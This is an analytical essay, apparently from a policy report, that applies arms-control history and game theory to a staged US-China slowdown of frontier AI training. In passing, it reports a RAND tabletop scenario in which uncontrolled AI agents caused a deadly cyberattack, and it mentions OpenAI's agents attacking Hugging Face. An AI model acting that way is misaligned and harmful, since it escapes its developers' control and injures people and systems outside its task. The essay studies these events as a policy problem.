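In *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, Lippert compared 22 agreements between rivals, from the peace treaties of 1919 to the Minsk agreements on Ukraine. He scored each agreement's success from 0 to 1, mainly by how long it lasted and whether its members went to war. He counted 13 successes, five partial successes and four failures. He then looked for combinations of four conditions associated with success or failure: great-power rivalry, national limits on forces, demilitarised areas, and an outside body with authority to carry out the agreement.

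Four agreements set national limits on rival great powers without an outside body or a demilitarised area: the London naval treaties, the Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935, the INF Treaty and a 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe. None fully succeeded. A limit on AI training between the United States and China would resemble them if the two countries policed it themselves. But an outside body would not guarantee success, since the treaties of 1919 had one and scored only 0.4.

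These scores are a poor measure of what a complying state loses. The INF Treaty scored 0.6, although it eliminated nearly 2,700 missiles and lasted 32 years. *Arms control agreements*, a statistical thesis on treaties from 1816 to 1987, compares military spending and conflict before and after agreements. This comparison also doesn't isolate the losses from a rival's cheating.

Studies that start from known violations cannot show how often states comply. Koch and colleagues examined Versailles, Krasnoyarsk, Iraq and North Korea, and concluded that authoritarian governments are more likely to cheat than democracies. But every case in their sample involved cheating, so they could not compare how often each kind of government complies. And Germany was a democracy during most of its Versailles violations. Koch and colleagues admit that critics might call the sample skewed, but reply that arms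 control agreements without any violation are rare. The Hoover Institution goes further, saying that all peacetime agreements between equals have suffered some cheating. Even if that is true, it does not distinguish minor violations, such as an overweight cruiser, from serious ones, such as a secret army.

The treaties that states sign are not a random sample either. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply because their treaties require little that they would not have done anyway. A government that expects to lose a lot if its rival cheats will usually refuse to sign, so the most dangerous pledges rarely appear in the record. The small losses at Krasnoyarsk and from the 9M729 are therefore weak evidence that a training halt would be safe.

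Violations that nobody discovered are missing too, which probably makes detection look faster than it is. They are less likely to have caused a disaster, since the victim would have noticed a lost war or a sudden threat. But some may have given the cheater an advantage it never had reason to use.

### Why AI may not follow the pattern

Governments have usually had years to respond to arms control violations. About six years passed between the first American complaint to Moscow about the 9M729 missile and the American withdrawal from the treaty. A hidden AI project could leave less time. Suppose it needs two years to gain a dangerous lead, inspectors take one year to find it, and the complying state needs three months for a new training run in response. To meet Nitze's standard, that state would have nine months to decide how to respond.

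Chips will also be harder to count than missiles. Ifft, writing about nuclear inspections, reports that the United States and Russia had high confidence in their counts of each other's deployed missiles and launchers. Unlike a launcher, a hidden stock of chips becomes more useful every year as training methods improve. But R Street's naval comparison seems too favourable to warships, because Japan could misreport tonnage for years even though it was easy to define.

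The Foreign Service Journal (2009) suggests asking whether a banned item is big and immovable or small and easy to hide. A large AI training site is big and immovable, like the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. The finished model is a file that a state can copy and store anywhere. The Soviet Union could restore much of America's warning time by tearing the radar down, but if a state caught with a secret model deleted it in front of inspectors, they would have no way to know whether another copy existed.

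The project's researchers would also keep what they had learned, as the Germans who trained at Lipetsk did. A complying state that found a hidden model might have to match it or defend against it, because the state could not be sure the cheater had given the model up.

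## How each side can misread what the other wants

Many governments have cheated on arms control agreements, but a government can also make the mistake of refusing a pledge that its rival would have kept. The psychologist Scott Plous called one form of this mistake a perceptual dilemma. *The Nuclear Arms Race* (Plous, 1993) defines it as a situation in which both sides like mutual arms reductions best and want above all to avoid disarming while the other side arms, but each believes that the other would most like to arm alone.

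The payoffs from the first assurance game show how this works:

| | State's real payoff | What its rival thinks the payoff is |
|---|---|---|
| T (it alone defects) | 7 | 10 |
| R (both comply) | 10 | 7 |
| P (both defect) | 3 | 3 |
| S (it alone complies) | 0 | 0 |

Each state prefers mutual compliance to cheating on a complying rival, but wrongly believes the other has the opposite preference and expects it to cheat. If its rival cheats, a state gets 3 points by cheating too and 0 by complying, so both cheat. Each ends up with 3 points instead of the 10 it would get from mutual compliance. Anyone who saw only their behaviour would think they were in a prisoner's dilemma.

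### What Plous asked, and whom

In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) surveyed the United States Senate and used "surrogate" political elites to stand in for Soviet leaders. He compared the answers with both countries' public declarations and concluded that the superpowers saw the payoffs differently and that neither saw them correctly.

To test what might lead two sides to cooperate, Plous (1987), in a sequel also called *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, placed people in either a prisoner's dilemma or a perceptual dilemma. When the other side kept to the status quo, participants in both games went on competing. When it made a series of disarmament moves, those in the perceptual dilemma cooperated significantly more than those in the prisoner's dilemma. In the 1993 study, Plous asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate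 what Soviet and American leaders preferred, and again argued that a perceptual dilemma fitted better than a prisoner's dilemma.

These surveys are weak evidence about the people who controlled the weapons. A senator may claim to prefer mutual disarmament because that answer sounds reasonable. Surrogates may think differently from the Politburo, and Australian and Israeli politicians could only report their impressions. Plous himself accepted in 1993 that the two countries' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War.

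The hydrogen bomb may be one such case. The psychologist Morton Deutsch writes that American leaders expected the Soviet Union to test the weapon and exploit the advantage if it developed one first, and that they were "probably right". Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, agreed in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a weakness, and would have gone ahead either way.

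### How mistrust can be rational

Plous blamed misperception, but two states can fail to cooperate even if both reason perfectly. Political scientist Andrew Kydd showed this in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. In his models, some states want security and would cooperate if their rival did, while others would exploit a cooperative rival. A state can't see which kind it faces, so it has to estimate the odds from its rival's actions.

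A state also has to consider what its rival thinks of it. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 70 percent chance that China wants mutual restraint. Even if China does want restraint, it might cheat because it fears the United States will, so suppose it would comply only 70 percent of the time. The chance that China complies is then 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent. With the payoffs above, the United States should comply only if that chance is more than 50 percent, so it should defect even though it thinks China probably wants restraint.

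Kydd also argued that if states learn from evidence, their beliefs should tend to move towards the truth, so a long conflict is a sign that at least one side may be untrustworthy rather than misunderstood. He thought Soviet expansionism had given the West good reason to mistrust the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

### "The Chinese won't pause"

On 8 September 2026, Bessent rejected a pause in AI development, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) offers two readings of this statement. The optimistic reading is that China's refusal is the only obstacle, so Chinese cooperation could change American policy. The pessimistic reading is that the United States might refuse to pause even if China cooperated.

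Taken literally, the remark describes a fear of being cheated, which a state in an assurance game would feel. Bessent has also expressed a wish to win. In May he called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead, and said this lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails, according to Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In November he told CNBC, "We must stay ahead," as Frudd reports. Wanting to stay ahead doesn't rule out a mutual halt, because a halt both countries kept would preserve the American lead.

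President Trump described Chinese preferences differently. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he told Fox News that both of them wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though he would oppose any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". If he reported Xi's view correctly, China wants some kind of restraint, but it is still unclear whether Xi would accept a limit on training.

Beijing's public response to calls for a slowdown seems to support Bessent. On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei's essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

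Besides a slowdown, Amodei wanted Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Even if China wanted an equal halt, it would have rejected this package, which would have kept it behind. Beijing's rejection is therefore poor evidence of how it would answer an offer of equal limits.

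China's strict regulation of AI at home also doesn't show that it would accept such an offer. Vesti.bg, a Bulgarian news site drawing on Bloomberg, reports that the Chinese leadership treats domestic control of AI and international competition as separate matters. Xi's calls to keep AI under human control are consistent with regulating Chinese companies while refusing foreign limits on what they develop.

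### Is China racing for the most advanced AI?

One view is that China has mostly pursued a different goal in AI from the United States. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that Beijing treats AI as infrastructure and has focused on spreading it through factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions Washington's belief that the two countries are in a decisive race for AGI whose winner would gain a permanent advantage. On this view, China would give up little that it badly wants by accepting a limit on the largest training runs.

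The other view is that China wants the lead but lacks the means to take it. The Center for American Progress notes that Xi has made clear his ambition to lead the world in AI, and McGuire thinks Beijing believes it can catch up. Chinese developers have stayed within about half a year of American ones despite having far fewer chips, which would be surprising if they had little interest in the most capable models.

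China's chip purchases fit either account. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they could buy with a licence, because China was building its own chip industry. A country in a sprint would probably take every good chip it could get, while one preparing for a long race might accept a slower start to avoid depending on its rival.

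The first view may be right about China's present priorities but a poor guide to what it would do during a halt. China has little prospect of overtaking the United States while American companies train at full speed. If they stopped, China could take the lead in about eight months, by McGuire's estimate of the gap, and a government that had not been racing might find the opportunity hard to resist. American officials therefore have only limited evidence, from China's behaviour today, of how it would respond.

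### How Beijing reads American aims

Chinese officials who suspect that the United States wants to dominate AI can find support in American documents. The Trump administration titled its 2025 action plan "Winning the AI Race". According to Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, the plan treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. The Center for American Progress notes that Trump's stated agenda includes "national and economic security and dominance".

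Chip controls strengthen the suspicion. In his September article on AI, the security minister Chen Yixin wrote that some countries use talk of national security as a cover for restricting others' access to advanced technology, according to The Insider, a Russian news site relaying the Washington Post. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that Beijing's question is what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

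Even if the United States only feared Chinese cheating, it might impose the same controls, because they reduce what China could do with a secret project. Beijing can't tell from the controls alone whether Washington wants protection or dominance, and the controls hold China back either way.

American talk of an AI race may also be aimed at an audience at home. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI companies use national security language to resist regulation. It cites Senator Ted Cruz, who contrasted American innovation with European-style rules when he announced a hearing on the AI race. A Chinese analyst who took such statements as a record of American war aims could overestimate the danger. Dismissing them all as lobbying would also be risky, because a politician can believe an argument and also use it to help a company.

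China Central Television, the state broadcaster, published what many observers took to be Beijing's conditions for talks in late August or early September. One was to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The Center for American Progress considers this a reasonable starting point, and suggests Beijing fears an uncontrollable model from a hurried American company more than one from a Chinese company it believes it can supervise.

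If that is right, Beijing has a strong reason to want American restraint and a weaker reason to restrain itself, because it sees a large danger from America's project and a small one from its own. It could sincerely support a mutual halt and still be tempted to cheat once the Americans had stopped.

### Suspicion in a simulated crisis

RAND exercises in 2025 gave some indication of how much American officials' choices depend on what they believe about China. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four simulated meetings of the National Security Council's senior members. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. They first faced a cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it.

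Before they knew what had caused the attack, participants in every exercise discussed who was most likely to blame. They said that if China had done it, the attack would be an act of war, and the United States should act to pre-empt China in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They thought the United States could hardly do both. Wrongly blaming China could therefore have made an enemy of the government whose help they most needed.

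Participants also looked for measures that made sense no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure. Like pledges worth keeping whatever the rival does, these measures don't require a correct guess about the rival.

The exercises did not test a treaty and could not show how Chinese officials would have reasoned. Another series of games produced a more favourable picture of China. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) reports that players acting as the Chinese government tended to prioritise safe AI and portrayed China as at least as careful as the United States. This is evidence of how the players imagine Beijing, and they may be wrong.

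### The price of each mistake

With the payoffs in the opening table, two countries that want a halt but race out of mistrust lose 7 points each. A country that complies while its rival cheats loses only 3 points compared with cheating too, so needless mistrust is the worse mistake. If a hidden project could give the cheater a decisive lead and S were −20, misplaced trust would lose the complying country 23 points, and a cautious government would have good reason to demand strong evidence before trusting its rival.

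People disagree about which mistake governments usually make. According to American Heritage, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argued that mental biases lead national leaders to exaggerate their adversaries' evil intentions and to misjudge how adversaries see them. By contrast, NIPP (2026), the institute that published Dodge and Hochberg's article, says American idealism about arms control has repeatedly led the country into agreements that its rivals used to gain an advantage.

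Jervis (1988) found both unwarranted suspicion and unwarranted trust in the history of how wars began, so neither is a safe default. Suspicion can also be self-fulfilling. Katzke and Futerman observe that the case for an American superintelligence project depends on the assumption that rivals are racing to build one. If the United States started a project on that assumption, it would give China a reason to race, and China's response would then seem to confirm the assumption.

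### Actions that reveal a preference

An action is informative if a state that wants mutual restraint would be much more likely to take it than a state that wants to win. Suppose American officials start with 60 percent confidence that China wants mutual restraint. The other percentages below are also invented:

| What China does | Chance if it wants restraint | Chance if it wants to win | American confidence afterwards |
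|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a speech about AI safety | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| Goes on training at full speed | 90% | 100% | 57% |
| Makes a costly pause that outsiders can check | 50% | 5% | 94% |

A Chinese speech barely changes American confidence that China wants restraint, because a government planning to cheat would give one too. Continued training also barely changes it, because a government that wanted restraint would still train while it feared its rival. A pause that requires sacrifice by China raises it a great deal. If China doesn't pause, confidence falls by less, to 44 percent, because many governments that want restraint would also be too afraid to pause first.

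In Kydd's account, a reassuring move must involve a large enough sacrifice that a state seeking victory would refuse to make it, yet be safe enough that a state seeking security would dare to. Mikhail Gorbachev made several such moves, including accepting the INF Treaty, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for an American promise.

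China could send a comparable signal by delaying a leading model or stopping a large training run for safety reasons, and letting foreign experts examine the evidence. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic reveal little about American policy, because the companies chose them. But the Center for American Progress says Washington itself has created a de facto licensing system for the most advanced American models while exempting Chinese open ones. A government that cared only about winning would hesitate to burden only its own companies. Beijing can't judge how strict the rules are, though, because Washington has kept them secret. The rules also apply to the release of models rather than their training.

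Admitting failures in detail would be another useful signal. Helen Toner thinks the United States could influence China by honestly showing what it has observed and how it is responding. A technical briefing on how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face would expose American weaknesses to a rival, so it would be a greater sacrifice than a speech, though a smaller one than a pause.

Even a costly signal can mislead if the other side reads too much into it. In 1987, the year he signed the INF Treaty, Gorbachev also approved a billion-dollar plan for secret biological weapons. His missile cuts were real, and they were good evidence that he wanted a less dangerous relationship with the West, but not that he was keeping the Biological Weapons Convention.

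## Agreements in stages that limit what a faithful state can lose

Two governments that distrust each other can start with a small part of a pledge and go further only while both comply. A cheater then gains only what it can take before its rival stops complying. Jervis recommended dividing bargains this way, and doing so doesn't require either side to know what the other really wants.

### From small bargains to repeated games

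The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why a series of small bargains can hold without a court to enforce them. Two sides that would never trust each other with a large bargain may each risk a small one. Each then has a reason to keep its word, because a side that cheats loses the later bargains.

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a Cold War procedure called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a modest step, carries it out on schedule and invites the other to reciprocate. If the rival does, the next step can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the first side retaliates just enough to restore the balance. Osgood insisted that no step should weaken a country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, which limited its potential losses from the start.

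The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested reciprocity in two computer tournaments, which he described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Programs written by game theorists and others played the prisoner's dilemma against each other many times. "Tit for tat", which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move, won both tournaments. With the payoffs from the report's first table (10, 7, 3 and 0), two tit-for-tat players have no reason to cheat if the chance of another round is at least 43 percent.

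Axelrod recommended dividing arms control treaties into many stages, so that each side has more chances to respond to a breach. But the programs in his computer tournaments received immediate, accurate information about their opponents' moves. A government monitoring another country's data centres will not have such prompt or reliable information, and a single false accusation could set off a long series of retaliations.

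### The nuclear initiatives of 1991

The presidents of the United States and the Soviet Union tried something similar in 1991. On 27 September, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield use, from surface ships and attack submarines, and take its long-range bombers off alert. He announced these steps without waiting for a treaty and called on the Soviet Union to do the same.

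Mikhail Gorbachev responded on 5 October with similar promises and a one-year halt to nuclear tests. Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended the promises in January 1992. By the middle of that year, the United States had brought home the weapons Bush had promised to withdraw, and Russia had collected the Soviet tactical weapons from the other former Soviet republics.

Neither side inspected the other's warheads. Western estimates of the Soviet tactical stockpile in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 to nearly 22,000, so the United States did not know how many warheads Moscow had before the cuts. Russian officials later reported a reduction of about three-quarters. American officials have accused Russia of not keeping all its promises, particularly those covering its ground forces.

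The United States probably lost little by keeping its pledge. Many of the weapons had lost their purpose when the Warsaw Pact collapsed. The United States also kept its long-range missiles and several hundred nuclear bombs in Europe, and it stored some naval weapons instead of destroying them, so it could have returned them to its submarines.

The initiatives support Osgood's belief that one government can get a rapid response by acting first. Gorbachev answered in eight days, whereas the treaty on long-range weapons that he and Bush had signed that July had taken nine years to negotiate. However, Bush began with a large step instead of a small one, and both governments already wanted to secure Soviet warheads before the country broke up. Rival governments also value AI training highly, so the episode is weak evidence that one would respond if the other paused its training.

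### A twelve-month slowdown in four stages

Suppose the United States and China agree to train AI at half their usual pace for twelve months, and each needs two months to detect the other's violation. If neither can leave early, a state whose rival cheats from the first day will comply alone for all twelve months.

Now suppose that the pledge lasts three months at a time, and that each state can decline to renew it. The complying state is worst off if the rival starts cheating just after the end of the first month. The evidence arrives just after the end of the third month, when the state has already renewed, so it has to keep the pledge until the end of the sixth. It complies alone for five months:

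longest time complying alone = length of a stage + detection lag

The state then needs time to return to full speed. The table assumes three months for this and converts the total delay into points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, at the recent pace of 15 points a year:

| Terms | Complies alone for at most | Including three months to restart | Ground lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One twelve-month pledge with no exit | 12 months | 15 months | 9 points |
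| Four quarterly stages | 5 months | 8 months | 5 points |
| Right to leave as soon as a violation comes to light | 2 months | 5 months | 3 points |

A right to leave immediately protects a state better than stages do, if its government uses that right. But Britain and France knew about many German violations in the 1920s and did little. A government that can't decide whether to leave a permanent pledge goes on complying, while a pledge that needs renewal lapses unless the government acts to continue it.

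The same delay would affect the two countries differently. McGuire estimates that the United States leads China by eight months. If the pledge were a complete halt, losing eight months would erase that lead, while the same loss would put China sixteen months behind. China might therefore want shorter stages than the United States, even if both had the same detection lag.

### When stages stop helping

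Stages give little protection if violations take longer to discover than a stage lasts. With a detection lag of eight months, a state in the quarterly scheme could comply alone for eleven months out of twelve, because at the nine-month renewal it would have evidence about only the first month. Even with monthly stages, it could comply alone for up to nine months. A two-month lag may be realistic for a declared data centre with inspectors, but a hidden site could take much longer to find.

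Stages also can't limit the size of a sudden gain. Suppose the cheater has a 2 percent chance each month of a breakthrough that gives it a decisive lead. If stages cut the time it can cheat from twelve months to five, the chance of a breakthrough falls from 22 percent to 10 percent. But a review planned for the third month doesn't help the complying state if the breakthrough comes in the second.

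The end date creates another problem, because in the last quarter of a twelve-month slowdown neither state has a later stage to lose by cheating. If both are in a prisoner's dilemma and know this, each expects the other to cheat in that quarter. Cooperating in the third quarter then can't earn cooperation in the fourth, so both have a reason to cheat in the third as well, and so on back to the start. Abraham and colleagues note that mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma that the players repeat a known number of times. The problem doesn't arise if the two countries can keep renewing the agreement, or if both prefer mutual restraint to cheating.

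### RAND's repeated game

Abraham and colleagues model a longer race in which their two countries choose between the baseline and accelerated pace in every round. AGI may arrive in any round, which ends the game with the payoffs of the one-shot model. Otherwise, each country receives an interim return, such as the profits from less advanced AI, and plays again.

In their simplest version, each country chooses one pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is stable if

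(chance AGI doesn't arrive this round) × (interim gain from restraint) > (chance it does) × (net gain from accelerating)

The interim gain is what a country earns per round when both are cautious, minus what it would earn by accelerating alone. In the earlier example with a shared danger of 10, accelerating alone improved a country's prospects by 16 points and so brought a net gain of 6. The interim gain then has to be at least this large:

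| Chance that AGI arrives in a round | Interim gain needed per round |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 points |
| 10% | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6 points |
| 90% | 54 points |

Cooperation is therefore easier when a breakthrough in any one round is unlikely and restraint brings large benefits in the meantime. The second condition may be hard to meet, because a country usually earns more when its companies release better models sooner. Restraint could still leave a country better off if it prevented accidents that drive customers away, or if the other country offered trade or technology in return.

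Cooperation becomes easier still if the countries can punish each other. Under a "grim trigger", both keep to the baseline pace until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. Suppose interim returns are the same at either pace. The cheater gains 16 points if AGI arrives before its rival responds, but cheating also starts a race with a shared danger of 10 points. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of AGI arriving in that round is above 10/16, or about 63 percent. With a shared danger of only 2 points, the threshold is about 13 percent.

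This is a reason to use short stages. A round lasts until the rival can respond, so it can't be shorter than the detection lag. If AGI has a 2 percent chance of arriving each month, the chance that it arrives within the quarterly scheme's five-month response time is 10 percent, which is below the 13 percent limit. Over the twelve-month pledge, the chance is 22 percent, so a state would gain by cheating.

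Punishment deters less near the end of the race, because AGI may arrive before the punishment begins. If the monthly chance of AGI rose to 5 percent, the chance over five months would be 23 percent, and even the quarterly agreement would fail. A government that foresaw this might cheat earlier. Abraham and colleagues assume a constant chance of AGI and leave a changing chance to future work. But the danger might grow as AGI came closer, which would strengthen the case for restraint at the same time as the threat of punishment weakened.

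### Conditions written into the pledge

Countries can also sign a pledge that takes effect only when AI reaches a certain level. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when AI systems "above a specified capability level" are developed. The Center for American Progress wants Washington and Beijing to agree on what counts as a "genuine security threat" that would require both to slow down. Neither country gives up anything until AI reaches the agreed threshold, which should make such a pledge easier to sign.

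But the country in front would reach the line first. As with a cap on training, the United States would then lose its lead within six to eight months even if China never cheated. The pledge would also start to bind when the countries were closest to the advantage they were competing for, and each government would have a reason to hide a test result showing it had crossed the line.

Each step also has to wait until inspectors have confirmed the last one. The two countries might begin by declaring their largest data centres and letting each other check a few, then slow training slightly, and slow it further only after both had passed inspection. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, instead warns against waiting for elaborate technical measures and recommends a "minimum viable slapdash deal" to buy time to develop them. Such a deal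 would start when detection was slowest, so it would be prudent only if the first restrictions were mild or very short.

A treaty can also release the complying state automatically. The naval treaty that Britain, France and the United States signed in 1936 limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, but its "escalator" clauses let them raise those limits if other countries built larger ships. Japan refused to accept the gun limit and, in 1938, to say whether it was exceeding the tonnage limit. These refusals were enough for the three governments to raise the limits to 16-inch guns and 45,000 tons without proving what Japan was building.

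An AI agreement could similarly treat a refused inspection as grounds for releasing a complying state from its obligations. This would save the time governments spend arguing over evidence, one of the delays in Nitze's standard. But if release were too easy, a false alarm could end a working agreement, and a state that wanted to leave could provoke a false alarm.

### Sharing discoveries with the follower

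The leader could also give the follower a reason not to race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states that build up AI knowledge through research. The first to learn enough makes a breakthrough, which the paper calls transformative AI, and wins the race. Research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. In the bargain the paper studies, the follower stops its research, and each time the leader makes a new discovery, it shares an older one with the follower, so the gap between them stays the same.

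Paying the follower to stay out of the race would often fail on its own. The gap would widen until the follower could no longer threaten to catch up, and the leader would then stop paying. A follower that expected this would refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its promise.

Sometimes the bargain works only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both sides cooperate when the follower is two discoveries behind. When it is only one behind, the follower would rather race and try to overtake the leader. When it is three or more behind, the leader no longer fears the follower enough to share.

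The bargain can hold for some parameter values even if the leader can't see whether the follower is doing secret research. The follower may decide that a small chance of winning isn't worth the expense and the risk of an accident, especially if the breakthrough is far away. In a separate version, the follower can't see the leader's discoveries, and the leader shares a discovery on a fixed schedule. In each version, only one side is unable to see the other's work. The first version also depends on the follower being unable to make much use of its secret discoveries without revealing them, which may not be true of a closed military project.

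Stafford and Trager's example is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to a draft that only restricted them, and the final version also promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. But alliances also gave many states a reason not to build weapons, and some studies find that states given civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek them.

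This would be a difficult bargain for the United States and China. China would have to let the United States win the race in return for a supply of older technology, and the United States would have to hand over some of the knowledge it now accuses Chinese companies of taking through distillation. The bargain would also remove only one of the two sources of danger, because the leader would continue its own research.

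### What the 2026 pacing proposals ask for

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development. They did not ask for the slowdown itself. Fortune (2026) reports that they wanted a way to verify that a slowdown was happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. OpenAI responded that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

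*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei said pacing does not mean halting training. He thought even one or two extra years before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used them for safety research.

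On 30 November, Amodei (2026) made more specific proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines an American law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work, and that an agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block models that passed certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a limit on computing power but proposes no specific levels.

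The law would apply only to American companies, so the United States would be complying alone from the start. Each wait would delay it by at most two or three months, and probably less, because people could keep working with older models. Three full waits would use up six to nine months, roughly the entire American lead. Amodei would protect that lead with controls on chips and data centres like those in his September essay, which Beijing rejected.

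Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls such measures experiments, not permanent commitments. Like Osgood's first steps, they are limited, public and meant to encourage imitation, but Amodei aims them at other companies, not Beijing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that critics want to go much further. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. If other countries did not adopt the same ban, America would be exposed indefinitely.

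The Center for American Progress made the proposal closest to a first reciprocal step. Before the September talks, it suggested that the United States and China publish their research on keeping AI under control and set up a working group on pacing. It argued that the United States might benefit from publishing even if China did not, because Chinese developers could use the research to make their models safer. A state could publish first at little risk, as long as it left out methods that also make models much more capable.

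### Patient cheaters and slow restarts

A government that planned to cheat could keep the early promises, which required little sacrifice, while it collected chips and waited for a more valuable stage. Compliance in the early stages is therefore only modest evidence that a state will comply in the later ones. Even if the two countries come to trust each other, they shouldn't make the stages much longer. If the last stage of a slowdown ran for six months instead of three, a state that took two months to detect cheating could comply alone for eight months instead of five.

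Still, a rival that complies for nine months in order to cheat in the last three has slowed down for nine months. Under a single long pledge, it could have cheated from the beginning, and without any pledge it could have trained at full speed throughout. The stages help such a rival only if the complying state monitors it less closely or gives up abilities it would otherwise have kept.

Slow restarts are a more serious problem, because the complying state keeps falling behind after it discovers the violation. Epoch estimates three months for a new training run, assuming the developer is already working at full strength. OpenAI resumed training in 2026 after an 11-day pause, but its staff and chips were still in place, so its restart is weak evidence of how a developer would recover from a year's halt.

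A slowdown is easier to reverse than a halt because teams and data centres keep working. During a halt, a state could keep its chips and unfinished models and let researchers prepare the next training run, but this would also help a cheater break out quickly. Reassigning researchers and dismantling some data centres would make it harder to resume training in secret, but a complying state would then need much longer to recover.
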